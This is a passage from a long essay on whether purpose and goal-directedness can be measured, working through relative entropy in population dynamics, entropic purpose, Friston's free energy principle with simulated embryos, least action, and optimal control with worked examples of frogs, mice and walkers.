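The second bracket is never negative, so s determines whether D rises or falls. If a loss subtracts less than a win adds, D falls and the population spirals in to the equal mixture. If a loss subtracts more, D rises and the population swings ever closer to losing one of its types. If they are equal, D stays constant and the population circles forever. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) extends this last result to all zero-sum games of this kind that have an equilibrium containing every type. The relative entropy to that equilibrium, which measures the amount left to learn, never changes, and almost every population returns again and again to nearly its starting mixture.

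Chance can also override selection in a small population. In Traulsen and Hauert's version with s = 0.5 and weak selection (an intensity of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), a population with fewer than about 842 members moves away from the equal mixture on average because of random births and deaths, even though it would settle there under the replicator equation.

These cycles also show why q must be the first argument. A population that passes through the shares (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in the zero-sum game keeps D(q||p) at 0.145 forever, but D(p||q) swings between 0.115 and 0.148. If s is slightly below 1, the equal mixture becomes evolutionarily stable and D(q||p) always falls, but D(p||q) still rises during part of each turn. In a Markov process with a stationary q, by contrast, neither quantity can rise.

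The order of the arguments also matters when the target lacks some of the types now present. For an all-defector target, D(p||q) is infinite as long as any cooperators remain, so it cannot measure progress. D(q||p) is −ln of the defectors' share. It is infinite only if a type present in the target has died out, in which case selection alone cannot bring the population to the target.

Even with q as the first argument, the measure fails to identify some states to which populations reliably return. *Periodic orbits in deterministic discrete-time evolutionary game dynamics* (2022) notes that, with more than two types, a state can attract every population near it without being evolutionarily stable. If such a state contains every type, Harper's theorem implies that D(q||p) cannot fall throughout a neighbourhood of it. The population sometimes moves further from the state, as measured by D, on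 its way back.

### Choosing the target

Nothing in these models acts from the future, since the molecule's next move depends on where it is now and a type's growth depends on the present population. The accounts also cover compensation easily, because D starts falling again if someone shakes the box and then leaves it alone.

The theorem does not distinguish goal-directed systems from others, because the gas meets its conditions, as does any other Markov process with a stationary distribution. Excluding systems that come to rest at equilibrium would rule out the gas, much as Deacon and García-Valdecasas separate terminal processes from target-directed ones. But the theorem gives no basis for that exclusion, because its proof holds whether or not energy is flowing through the system.

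The source test raises a deeper difficulty, because q in the box comes from the sizes of the chambers and the hole. Anyone who knows these sizes can work out how p will change at every moment, and can then calculate q from that. Saying that the molecule moves *in order to* bring about q adds nothing to this explanation. The theorem also does not single out one target. If a solid wall replaces the hole, every division of probability between the chambers is stationary, and the theorem applies to all of them.

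Baez and Pollard show that any distribution without zeros can be rewritten in terms of energy, so saying that the system seeks low energy need not explain more than saying that it approaches the target distribution. They choose any temperature T and define the energy difference between states i and j as −T ln(q_i/q_j). The small chamber then has an "energy" 2.2T higher than the large one, although the molecule has the same physical energy in both. They describe energy and temperature in this use as useful metaphors.

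Inferring q from the dynamics also means that a system can never count as missing its target. The earlier thermostat is set to 20 °C, but an open window holds the room at 18.5 °C. If the temperature fluctuates a little, its stationary distribution centres on 18.5 °C, so the thermostat counts as reaching its target perfectly. Suppose an acorn's three states are acorn, oak and dead. Because oaks also die, the only stationary distribution puts all the probability on dead, which makes death the acorn's target.

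The target q can instead come from outside the process, such as a distribution centred on a thermostat's dial setting. If the temperature typically strays by half a degree, opening the window raises D(p||q) from 0 to 4.5. This increase is a sensible description of a system missing its goal, but the theorem no longer applies, because this q is not stationary while the window is open.

In some evolutionary models, q is an independent feature of the environment. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) treats each type as carrying an implicit forecast of conditions, and shows that selection favours the type whose forecast has the smallest relative entropy from the actual frequencies. Suppose that 70 per cent of years are wet, and that a plant type's growth in each kind of year is proportional to the probability it implicitly assigns to that kind. A type that assigns 70 per cent to wet years then outgrows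 one that assigns 50 per cent by 0.082 a year on a logarithmic scale, so if they start in equal numbers, it is ten times as common after 28 years. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) connects a similar advantage to how much free energy an organism converts into work. In the plant example, a meteorologist could measure q without observing the plants. This is the most convincing answer to the source test among these models, though it depends on the assumed link between forecasts and growth, and it identifies what selection favours rather than what any one plant is trying to do.

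If q is independent of the dynamics, a successful goal-seeker can also make the measure rise. William James gave a suitable example in 1890, quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar. A frog trapped there will explore until it swims back down, round the rim and up to the air. James contrasted the bubbles' fixed path with the frog's fixed end and varying means.

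Suppose q favours places near the air, with probability 0.90 for the open surface, 0.09 for the top of the jar and 0.01 for the rim below. For a frog whose position is certain, D(p||q) is −ln of the probability that q gives to that position. The divergence is 2.4 at the top of the jar, rises to 4.6 at the rim, and drops to 0.1 at the surface. For a trapped bubble, it stays at 2.4. The frog therefore appears further from its goal than the bubble when it is at the rim, halfway through its escape.

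A different q could avoid this by giving the rim a higher probability than the top of the jar, but choosing it requires already knowing that the way out leads past the rim. Optimal control handles such detours with a cost-to-go, calculated backwards from the end. Some of its models use relative entropy as the cost of steering a system away from its usual behaviour. The free energy principle instead starts from a distribution of preferred states.

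The account also fails the test of error under either choice of q. If q allows for one cell in ten to be of type B, a cell of that type is not a mistake. A tissue could also have exactly the right proportions with half its cells in the wrong places. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another, and the distributions leave out facts that determine whether a particular cell has malfunctioned.

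### Entropic purpose

Parker, Jeynes and Walker (2025), in *A Metric for the Entropic Purpose of a System*, try to measure purpose without a target distribution. They follow Claude Shannon, who measured the information in a message by how unpredictable it is and set aside what it means. They want an equally impersonal measure of purpose, which they call *entropic purpose* and describe as a weaker form of purpose in the ordinary sense.

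Their definition borrows from mechanics, where physicists can find a system's path from a function called the Lagrangian. Adding up the Lagrangian along a path gives a quantity called the action, and the actual path is one where small changes make no difference to the action, often because it is at a minimum. Parker and colleagues construct a "purposive" Lagrangian, L_P, that involves time but not space. They treat time as a complex number, with one part, t, for reversible change and another, τ, for irreversible change. Entropic purpose is the integral

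P = ∫ L_P dz

along the system's path through this two-dimensional time.

They show that L_P satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation, the standard condition for such a path, and name the result the Principle of Least (entropic) Purpose. They then argue that P equals the Shannon information the system creates. To calculate that information, they integrate the Hamiltonian, a companion function that in ordinary mechanics usually gives the energy. In their system the Hamiltonian is just minus the Lagrangian, apart from a constant that they drop. Once they have adjusted for the sign, the two integrals come out the same:

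2cm_S(tθ − τ ln(τ/T))

Here θ is the angle whose tangent is τ/t, T is √(t² + τ²), c is the speed of light and m_S is a constant called entropic mass. Both integrals are zero when τ is zero, that is, when nothing irreversible happens.

The equality therefore follows almost directly from the chosen definitions. We could learn something about purpose from it only if we already had a reason to think that L_P represents purpose. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a separate measure of entropic purpose might seem superfluous or even tautological. They reply that purpose is oriented to the future, and that the Euler–Lagrange equation captures this because the whole path satisfies a minimum principle. But they also observe that a ray of light takes the path of least time to its destination for the same reason, and by this standard light is oriented to the future too.

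Parker and colleagues' calculation assumes that a system creates no noise, so that all the entropy it produces counts as information. For real systems, the result depends heavily on this assumption, because they also hold that noise and information are physically indistinguishable. On their account, a string of bits is information if a procedure exists for decoding it. The same string could be the result of a hundred random coin tosses or an encrypted letter, so an observer who has only the string cannot tell how much entropic purpose went into it.

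Even with that settled, the measure contains no term for what a system is aiming at. A mouse might make ten two-way choices on its way to some cheese and ten more while running from a cat. If all the choices were equally unpredictable, the mouse would create ten bits each time, and the two journeys would have the same entropic purpose. Because the definition includes no target, it also can't represent the mouse failing to reach one.

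The thermostat is a problem for any proposal to equate purpose with creating information. The better it works, the more predictable the room's temperature becomes, and a perfectly predictable record contains no Shannon information. A faulty thermostat that let the temperature vary unpredictably would produce a record with more information. The heater's output also contains information, but in a good thermostat it mostly follows the weather, so little of that information is new.

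Parker and colleagues leave the Lagrangians of particular systems to future work, but they suggest that researchers could study foraging animals by estimating the information the animals generate as they collect and use sensory data. This might well be a useful measure of how much an animal explores. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) requires more of a goal-directed system, which must acquire reliable information about its surroundings and use it to control its behaviour in ways that keep the system going.

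## The free energy principle and preferred states

The fall of relative entropy does not explain where the target distribution comes from. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that the target is part of a model, inside the system, of what the system should sense. His *free energy principle*, which he has developed since 2005, treats a living thing as if it acted to keep its sensations unsurprising. A fish's model assigns a very high probability to being in water and a very low one to being on a riverbank, so a stranded fish that flops back into the river makes its sensations match its model.

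### Surprise at the boundary

The principle needs a boundary between a system and its surroundings, which Friston calls a *Markov blanket*. Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *Knowing one's place*, use the surface of a cell as an example. The surface has sensory states, which the outside influences and the inside does not, and active states, which the inside influences and the outside does not. The inside and outside affect each other only through these states.

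The system's *generative model* assigns probabilities to the hidden states of the world, s, and to the sensations, o, that they cause. The *surprise* of a sensation is −ln P(o), so improbable sensations are more surprising. Calculating P(o) exactly is usually too hard, because it means adding up every possible cause of the sensation. Variational free energy is a more manageable substitute:

F = −ln P(o) + D(b||P(s|o))

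Here b is the system's current belief about the hidden state, and P(s|o) is the belief that Bayes's rule would give. A "belief" is only a probability distribution that the internal states encode, and does not imply consciousness. Relative entropy is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. F is a statistical quantity, distinct from thermodynamic free energy.

Suppose a mouse thinks it equally likely that a cat is near or far, and then hears a rustle. If rustles have a probability of 0.8 when the cat is near and 0.2 when it is far, the rustle had an overall probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0.69. While the mouse's belief that the cat is near stays at 0.5, F is 0.92. If the mouse raises that belief to 0.8, as Bayes's rule requires, F falls to 0.69. No other belief gives a lower F, so the mouse can reduce F further only by acting to change what it senses. Friston calls perceiving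 and acting in this way *active inference*.

### Choosing between two hiding places

To choose an action, the mouse has to compare sensations it has not yet had. Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, set out a formula for this, *expected free energy*, which has two terms. In simpler notation, for an action a,

G(a) = D(p_a||q) + A(a)

where p_a gives the probabilities of the outcomes that the system predicts if it does a, and q gives the probabilities it prefers. The relative entropy between them is the *risk*. The *ambiguity*, A(a), measures how poorly the system's senses would tell it which outcome had occurred. It is the average entropy of the sensations once the outcome is fixed.

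The mouse prefers the cat to stay away, with q = (0.9, 0.1). Under the floorboards, the cat will stay away with probability 0.8, but the pipes are so noisy that a rustle is equally likely whether or not the cat has come. Behind the stove, the cat will stay away with probability only 0.6, but the mouse would hear it perfectly.

| Hiding place | Chance the cat stays away | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
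|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floorboards | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Stove | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

The mouse goes behind the stove because it can hear better there. If it could hear equally well in both places, it would choose the floorboards. A system that minimises expected free energy therefore favours actions that provide information as well as those that lead to its preferred outcomes.

A hole in the wall that the cat could never reach would, oddly, have a higher risk (0.11) than the floorboards, because a certainty does not match a preference of 0.9. Changing the preference to 0.999 fixes this case, but it means that q must specify both which outcome the mouse wants and the ideal probability of the other outcome.

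Nothing in the formula acts from the future. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) write that the future can be said to "cause" the past only in the sense that present beliefs about the future influence present actions. An agent can also prefer something that doesn't exist. Friston and colleagues note that the hidden states in a generative model need not be real, which would allow a cat to wait at a mousehole with no mouse in it.

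### Eight cells that find their places

*Knowing one's place* applies these ideas to an embryo. Friston and colleagues simulated eight cells that had to form a simple body with a head, a trunk and a tail. Each cell could move on a flat surface and release four chemical signals. All eight started in the same place, with the same model and almost no information about which part of the body they would become.

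The researchers built the target shape into that model. The model listed eight locations, the signals a cell at each location should release, and the concentrations it should sense there. They also gave each cell a prior expectation that it belonged at one of the locations, without specifying which. An external chemical gradient oriented the body, and the cells' sensitivity to each other's signals increased steadily.

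The assignment of cells to places emerged during the simulation. Each cell could infer its place only from the signals of other cells, whose own places were not yet settled. Each cell moved to reduce the mismatch between the signals it sensed and those it predicted, and released the signals that fitted its current estimate of its place. The cells spread out quickly and began to differentiate at about the eighth of 32 time steps. Their total free energy rose briefly as they dispersed too fast, then fell sharply. When the researchers stopped the run, the shape was recognisable but imperfect, and some cells had not yet settled between head and trunk or between trunk and tail.

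In a second simulation, Friston and colleagues cut the embryo in two after eight steps and duplicated the cells in each half. The cells that had been heading for the tail partly lost their identities and then built a whole body, including a head. The other half did the same more slowly. The cells compensated in the way Ernest Nagel and William James had in mind, without a central controller directing their movement.

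The duplication matters, though, because it restored the number of cells to eight. *"Constraining" the probability toward a specified attractor* describes a harder case that the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser reported in 1945. Newts whose cells were twice the normal size had normal-sized ducts made of half as many cells. A model with one place for each cell does not explain this, because half the places would stay empty.

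Friston and colleagues also disrupted the signals without changing the cells' model. When they weakened the cells' response to the external gradient, the cells failed to migrate and differentiate properly. When they made the cells less sensitive to the signal that head cells release, the embryo developed a smaller head. Each cell still encoded the target that these embryos missed, so the account handles failure better than one that infers the target from where the process ends. It does less well on the source test, because the researchers chose the target, and they call the model "fairly arbitrary". They suggest that genes encode its parameters in real cells, but the simulation shows only that such a model would be enough to build a simple shape.

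### From steady states to goal states

Franz Kuchling, Friston, Georgi Georgiev and Michael Levin tried to give this account a basis in physics in *Morphogenesis as Bayesian inference* (2020). Pio-Lopez, Kuchling and colleagues (2022), in *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry*, summarise the argument. It starts with a system that random forces disturb but that has settled into a steady state, so that each state x has a fixed long-run probability p(x). Define

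L(x) = −ln p(x)

Apart from a circulating motion and random jolts, the system moves downhill on L, towards its more probable states. The next step is to separate the system from its surroundings with a Markov blanket and replace L with variational free energy, an upper bound on L. The internal and active states then move downhill on free energy. Pio-Lopez and colleagues describe its low points as "attractor states, or goal states", such as the target shape of an embryo.

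Kuchling and colleagues used this approach to simulate flatworms that regenerate with two heads or two tails. They also simulated the first steps of cancer by making one cell infer incorrectly what it should sense and do. They could cause or correct such defects by changing how the cells made inferences, but not their model of the body.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues then varied *precision*, which determines how much weight a cell gives to a signal or a prior belief. When all eight cells gave far too much weight to sensory signals, they all became gut cells and stayed in a ring. When they all started with too strong a belief that they were gut cells, they behaved as gut cells for 28 steps before partly recovering. This gives the account a plausible notion of error, because a cell can infer the wrong position from good signals. But a level of precision counts as wrong because it prevents the cells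 from reaching the target, so this notion of error depends on having the right target to begin with.

They tested one prediction on frog embryos. Thioridazine, an antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine receptors, may reduce sensory precision, so they expected it to disrupt development. Across six trials of 100 embryos each, 13.5 per cent of the treated embryos had abnormal faces, compared with none of the controls. The result gives the theory little support. One trial produced 55 of the 81 abnormal faces, and the model could not predict which defects would occur. Levin and a colleague had already found that drugs acting on dopamine and other signalling pathways cause defects in frog embryos. The experiment also did not measure whether the drug changed the cells' precision, which would connect the defects to active inference.

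### Grading goals by temporal depth

Beni and Friston accept that a cooling cup of tea is goal-directed in a basic sense, since it tends towards room temperature. They propose distinguishing it from a person by the *temporal depth* of the generative model, meaning how far it extends into the past and future. The tea's rate of cooling depends only on the current temperature difference, whereas someone who adds cold milk or takes a small test sip is comparing the consequences of possible actions. In their terms, some systems minimise only variational free energy in the moment, while planners also minimise expected free energy. They group evolution with the tea because natural selection works on the organisms that exist now and doesn't compare possible futures.

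Planning depth does affect behaviour, as the frog trapped under a jar shows. If the frog always knows where it is, ambiguity is zero, and the risk of each position is the divergence calculated earlier. Looking one step ahead, the frog stays at the top (risk 2.4) rather than swimming down to the rim (4.6). Looking two steps ahead, it compares staying twice (4.8) with going to the rim and then the surface (4.6 + 0.1, or 4.7), and it leaves. A longer dive would require looking further ahead. The same target can explain the detour, provided the frog's model extends far enough into the future.

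Temporal depth has limits as a measure of goal-directedness. Beni and Friston sort systems into kinds but give no procedure for assigning them a number. More foresight doesn't necessarily mean a stronger goal, since a chess player who calculates ten moves ahead may care less about winning than one who calculates three. The eight simulated cells had no plans at all, so this standard would put an embryo that rebuilds its head after being cut in half in the same category as the tea, which doesn't plan, rather than the tea drinker, who does.

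It is also unclear how an observer could tell how deep a system's model is. For example, a model with foresight might fit the detours of *Portia* spiders even if the spiders only follow their simple visual rule. Beni and Friston themselves warn against treating features of these models as literal features of the systems.

### A new Hamilton's principle?

Some of the free energy principle's authority comes from its supposed link to Hamilton's principle, the rule in mechanics that a system follows a path that makes the action stationary. Friston wrote in 2008 that one of his methods was "basically a restatement" of Hamilton's principle, and later papers claim that living systems conform to it. If the two principles were equivalent, biologists could assume that living systems minimise free energy, much as physicists assume the laws of motion.

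Radomski and Dołęga argue that the free energy principle cannot both be equivalent to Hamilton's principle and apply to organisms. Hamilton's principle applies to systems that conserve energy and whose laws work equally well backwards in time, but organisms constantly lose energy to their surroundings and their processes are irreversible.

Physicists can extend Hamilton's principle to some systems that lose energy, and Kuchling and colleagues use such an extension. They add a term for friction proportional to speed and describe the average motion of many particles instead of each one's. Radomski and Dołęga reply that living things lose energy in more complicated ways. They also object that averaging lets the modeller choose the system to suit the result. If a group of cells does not fit, the modeller can draw the boundary around larger groups until one fits.

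They recommend the weaker claim that the two principles are analogous. Ohm's law for electric current and Poiseuille's law for fluid in a pipe have the same mathematical form, but this does not mean that water obeys the laws of electricity.

Friston can accept the analogy without giving up much of his mathematics. In 2015 he and his colleagues described their formalism as sitting "on top of" classical physics, and said it assumed only that the world is a random dynamical system. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) defends generative models more practically, as especially useful for studying adaptation and the growth of form. But that usefulness has to be shown case by case, and the thioridazine experiment is a weak first example.

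### Pendulums and candles

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object in *A Matter of Time* that pendulums, power grids and candles may have probabilistic steady states, as organisms do. If an observer can attribute agency to anything with an identifiable preferred state, the concept of agency no longer distinguishes a system's own norms from those a user or observer applies to it.

The mathematics supports this objection. In *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) identify a wide class of steady-state systems whose internal states appear to infer what is outside them. That breadth suits a general theory of physical systems but is a problem for a definition of purpose. Beni and Friston respond by counting the candle as purposive but ranking it low. Temporal depth, rather than free energy, must then do all the work of distinguishing it from more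 purposive systems.

López-Díaz and Gershenson would instead ask whether a system regenerates the organisation that keeps it going. The philosopher Kathryn Nave draws a similar distinction in a passage from her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), which opens *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired. She writes that an organism's structures channel flows of energy and also depend on those flows to exist. A pendulum's rod, by contrast, would still exist if the pendulum stopped swinging.

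### Preferred or merely probable

The free energy principle uses probability both to describe what usually happens to a system and to represent what it prefers. The publisher's summary of Nave's *A Drive to Survive* identifies this dual use as central to the principle, which holds that a system must keep exhibiting its "most likely" pattern of activity to survive. In the argument from steady states, L is −ln p(x), so saying that a system seeks low values of L means only that it tends to go where it is usually found. In this sense, a ball in a bowl that someone keeps shaking "prefers" the bottom because it is usually found there.

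Frequencies and preferences can conflict. Suppose a hungry mouse finds cheese on only one run in ten. If q comes from this record, q = (0.1, 0.9), and an action that guaranteed cheese would have a risk of 2.3, while one that left the mouse hungry nine times out of ten would have a risk of 0. Minimising risk would therefore lead the mouse to avoid guaranteed cheese. A modeller can prevent this by setting q = (0.9, 0.1), but then the modeller has supplied the mouse's goal.

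Defenders can reply that the relevant probabilities belong to the type of organism. Pio-Lopez and colleagues write that an organism has to stay within a limited range of states defined by its phenotype, meaning its characteristic form and way of life. This works well for body temperature, since healthy mice are nearly always warm, but poorly for acorns, most of which never become oaks. If "characteristic" means "healthy", acorns are no longer a problem, but biologists must know what health is before they can write down q.

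The most promising reply is that the organism physically encodes the preference, as the eight simulated cells did. Researchers could then look for the encoding and try to change it. Friston and colleagues note that briefly altering the electrical connections between a flatworm's cells can permanently change the form it regenerates, producing worms that continue to grow two heads. Two-headed flatworms are rare, so the form these animals restore isn't simply the usual one for their species. The worm seems to store a target that experimenters can rewrite. This is good evidence for an internal reference, but William Powers's control theory also includes one, without using free energy.

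## Optimal control and paths computed back from their end

A thermostat's dial and a flatworm's stored body plan each represent an end without determining the best way to reach it. Optimal control theory takes a cost function and works out the best action in every situation. Richard Bellman in the United States and Lev Pontryagin in the Soviet Union developed its modern form in the 1950s. Engineers use it for rockets and robots, and some biologists now describe embryonic development in its terms. The theory is a natural candidate for an account of final causes because its standard calculation starts from the end and works back to the present.

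### The cost still to pay

An optimal control problem describes how a system's state, x, changes when a controller takes an action, u. A *running cost*, ℓ(x, u), builds up along the way, for example as fuel or effort. A *terminal cost*, φ(x), depends on where the system is at the deadline, T. The controller has to minimise the total

∫ ℓ(x, u) dt + φ(x(T))

The cheapest action now may lead to large costs later. Bellman dealt with this by giving each state a *cost-to-go*, v(x), which is the least total cost the controller still has to pay from there until the end. If time passes in steps, the cost-to-go satisfies Bellman's equation:

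v(x) = min_u { ℓ(x, u) + E[v(x′)] }

Here x′ is the next state, and E averages over any randomness. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, points out that the cost-to-go contains everything relevant about the future, so a controller given this function can choose well by looking only one step ahead.

The frog trapped under a jar shows the advantage. Suppose that each step it spends away from the air has a cost of one unit. No cost remains at the surface, so v = 0 there. The rim of the jar is one step from the surface, so it has v = 1, and the top of the jar has v = 2. As the frog escapes, its cost-to-go falls from 2 to 1 to 0, whereas its relative entropy to the target rose at the rim. With these three values, the frog can escape by moving to the neighbouring place with the lowest value at each step, without planning the whole route.

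The calculation starts at the end because the cost-to-go there is the terminal cost. Someone catching a train at eight reasons the same way. The walk takes 20 minutes and breakfast takes 10, so the alarm has to ring at 7:30. Once set, the clock responds only to the present time. It rings at 7:30 even if the railway cancels the train at 7:45, so the train cannot be acting on it from the future.

### A walker who stops short

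Suppose that a walker on a straight path chooses their own speed, so that dx/dt = u, and wants to be near a mark, g, at time T. Let the total cost be

½∫u² dt + (c/2)(x(T) − g)²

where c sets the importance of missing the mark relative to effort. Because effort grows with the square of speed, a steady pace costs less than an uneven one over the same distance. A walker at x with T − t left therefore has to choose only one speed, and will finish at x + u(T − t). Setting the derivative of the remaining cost to zero gives

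u = −c(x − g)/(1 + c(T − t))

*Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2008) derives the same rule for a target at zero and shows that it stays optimal when random noise disturbs the motion.

With c = 9, T = 1 and g = 1, a walker who starts at 0 walks at a constant 0.9 and finishes at 0.9. The total cost is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for walking all the way to the mark, so the walker does better by stopping short. If someone pushes the walker back to 0 at t = 0.5, the rule raises the speed to 1.64, and the walker finishes at 0.82. The walker compensates for the push but ends further from the mark, while g remains 1.

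This rule, like the thermostat's, uses only what is available in the present. The thermostat's k is constant, but the strength of the response here, c/(1 + c(T − t)), grows as the deadline approaches, from 0.9 at the start to 1.64 halfway through and 9 at the end.

Pontryagin's method reaches the same answer with a second variable, p, which measures how much a small step forward would reduce the cost still to come. The value of x is known at the start, but p is fixed only at the end, where the terminal cost gives p(T) = −c(x(T) − g). In general, p changes over time, and its equation has to be solved backwards from this condition. Here p is constant because the running cost doesn't depend on position, and the best speed is u = p. The walker finishes at x(T) = p, so p = 9(1 − p), which again gives 0.9. Although p is computed from a condition at the end, it equals minus the slope of the present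 cost-to-go.

This framework can also separate error from failure. A walker who walks at 0.5 without any disturbance incurs a cost of 1.25 instead of 0.45, and the excess measures how badly they chose. A walker who follows the rule but gets pushed has made no error. The walker's goal is less clear. If it is to stand at the mark, even an undisturbed walker who follows the rule misses it, but if it is to minimise the cost, the same walker succeeds.

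### Least action

The walker's running cost also appears in mechanics. For a free particle of unit mass, the action is ½∫u² dt, so a puck sliding over frictionless ice at speed 0.9 follows the same path as the undisturbed walker. But if someone moves the puck back to position 0 at t = 0.5 without changing its speed, it ends at 0.45. Both paths satisfy a minimum principle, but only the walker follows a rule that depends on where the mark is.

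Physicists once took such principles as evidence of final causes. In 1637 René Descartes explained the law of refraction by comparing light to a tennis ball whose speed changes at a boundary. Pierre de Fermat derived the same law in 1662 by assuming that light takes the quickest path. As Stern recounts, Descartes's explanation implied that light travels faster in denser media such as water, Fermat's implied that it travels slower, and Léon Foucault's measurements in 1850 supported Fermat. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who thought that final causes could lead to predictions that efficient causes would hardly have suggested. Fermat's success fits that claim, but Foucault's experiment measured the speed of light and did not test whether light aims to take the quickest path.

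The name "least action" also overstates the principle, which only requires the action to be stationary. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) shows that the action is a minimum for short enough paths but usually a saddle point for long ones, where some nearby paths have more action and others less. It is never a true maximum, although Joseph-Louis Lagrange wrote that it could be.

A ball at rest in a frictionless bowl shows that the path an object actually takes need not have the least action. Suppose the ball has unit mass and would take 6.28 seconds to swing back and forth once. If it stays at the bottom for 4 seconds, its action is zero. An imaginary path that moves out smoothly to a small distance a and back in the same 4 seconds has an action of about −0.38a², while a path that wiggles quickly has a positive action. A moving path can have less action than staying at rest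 whenever the interval is longer than half the time of a full back-and-forth swing.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything teleological remains. *Between Laws and Models* observes that these principles are equivalent to differential equations that describe the motion from moment to moment, and argues that an interpretation in terms of efficient causes is at least as good. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, contends that the teleological reading failed because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, not because of a philosophical argument or an experiment. Yemima Ben-Menahem dismisses the reading because least action follows from quantum theory as a limiting case. Glick, in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, replies that a derived principle can still have metaphysical implications. Glick interprets least action as a constraint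 on a system's whole history, which explains the motion without causing it.

Such a constraint would also conflict with some accounts of efficient causes. *Dispositions and the principle of least action* (Katzav, 2004) argues that least-action explanations are incompatible with a world that consists only of objects and their dispositions. *Dispositions and the principle of least action revisited* (2015) argues that the conflict is less serious than it seems.

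Even if Glick is right, the constraint applies to pucks and planets as much as to mice, so it cannot distinguish purposive systems from others. The principle also compares only paths that share both endpoints. The calculation takes whatever place the ball reaches as the endpoint, so the ball can't miss it. The walker's cost function allows any final position, so it can represent a missed target.

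### Steering a random process

Noise doesn't change the walker's rule, but it can change the best plan in other problems. Kappen describes a spider going home from a bar. The short way is over a narrow bridge, but a drunken spider would probably fall into the lake, so it should walk round. Noise can also make it best to delay a choice. Suppose a particle disturbed by noise of unit strength has to pass through one of two narrow slits, at −1 and +1. With two units of time left, a particle at 0.5 should steer back towards the middle at a speed of 0.13, because noise may still carry it to either slit. With half a unit left, it should steer at a speed of 0.52 towards the slit at +1. At first, therefore, the controller aims to get the particle through one of the slits, but not through either one in particular.

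Todorov and Kappen each found a class of noisy problems in which Bellman's equation becomes much easier to solve. They start with a *passive process*, p(y|x), which gives the probability of moving from x to y without any control. The controller can choose a different policy, u(y|x), but each step adds the relative entropy D(u||p) to the total cost, along with any cost attached to the states. Relative entropy here measures how strongly the controller steers, whereas in the earlier theorems it measured the distance to a target.

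Todorov's simplest example is a coin that a controller can bias, with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin fair has an average cost of 0.5, and forcing it to land tails has a cost of ln 2, or 0.69. The lowest-cost policy has an average cost of 0.38 and still allows heads with probability 0.27.

In general, let the *desirability* of a state be z(x) = e^(−v(x)), which is high where the cost-to-go is low. The controller has to minimise D(u||p) plus the expected cost-to-go of the next state. This sum equals a constant plus the relative entropy from u to the policy

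u*(y|x) = p(y|x) z(y) / Σ p(y′|x) z(y′)

The best choice is therefore u*, which raises or lowers the probability of each move according to the desirability of the state it leads to.

If the only other cost is a terminal cost φ, the desirability of a state is the average of e^(−φ) over all the ways the passive process might end from there. The controller therefore favours moves after which the system would probably end with a low terminal cost even without further control. If states along the way also carry costs, the controller must avoid the high-cost ones too.

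In the limiting case, the terminal cost is zero at the target and infinite everywhere else. Desirability is then the probability that the passive process will reach the target. Suppose that a mouse in a corridor steps left or right with equal probability, and the target is to be two places to the right of its starting point after four steps. Without control, the mouse succeeds with probability 1/4. Its chances are 3/8 after a first step to the right and 1/8 after a first step to the left, so a controlled mouse should step right with probability ½ × (3/8) ÷ (1/4), or 3/4. If it steps left, it must take three steps to the right to reach the target, and the policy makes it do so with certainty.

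Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, trace this construction to Joseph Doob. They stress that it changes the original process as little as possible and produces the same paths, with the same frequencies, as running the original process many times and discarding every run that misses the target. As c grows, the walker's rule also approaches this construction. It becomes u = (g − x)/(T − t), the average pull in a *Brownian bridge*, which is a random motion conditioned on being at g at time T. *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes* (2026) uses such bridges as test cases.

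This equivalence creates a serious problem for the discrimination test. Suppose an experimenter films 1,600 mice wandering at random for four steps and keeps only the roughly 400 films that end at the target. In about 300 of these, the mouse first steps right. In the rest, it first steps left, then turns round and goes straight to the target. Anyone who saw only these films would see compensation, although none of the mice was trying to get anywhere. To reveal the effect of this selection, the experimenter would have to push some mice off course and keep all the films.

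Physics has similar cases that involve no film editor. *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (Chetrite and Touchette, 2015) studies systems whose long-run average behaviour happens to be very unusual. It shows that the random motion leading to such a fluctuation looks as if an optimal controller had steered it. But a particle that strays from its usual position by chance is not aiming for the place where it ends up.

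The same mathematics can nevertheless produce real plans. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) had a program move a tower of four blocks to another position, one block at a time. They fixed the final arrangement as if someone had already observed it and calculated the probable moves leading to it. The program dismantled the tower until every position held one block, then rebuilt it in the right place. Like the frog, it had to move away from its goal, by an obvious measure, before reaching it.

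Kappen shows that a controller in this class can instead calculate forwards, by simulating many possible futures of the passive process from the present state and weighting each by how well it ends. The best action is the weighted average of the directions in which these futures start. This gives the same policy as calculating backwards, so calculating backwards is a convenience and cannot by itself be what makes behaviour goal-directed.

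The choice of passive process also affects the result. The relative-entropy cost is infinite for any move the passive process could never make, so the controller can't jump straight to the target, but it also can't do anything that couldn't happen by chance. It is clear how a drifting particle moves without control, but the passive process for a mouse might be random wandering, its usual habits or lying still, and each would imply a different amount of effort.

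### A cost for every rule

All these methods start with a cost and derive behaviour from it. Someone who wants to discover a system's goal has to work in the opposite direction, and the first result is discouraging. Take any rule, u = κ(x), and define the running cost as

|u − κ(x)|²

For any rule describing how a system behaves, we can define a cost that is zero when the system follows the rule and positive when it doesn't. Every rule is therefore optimal for some cost, including the rule that describes a ball rolling down the side of a bowl.

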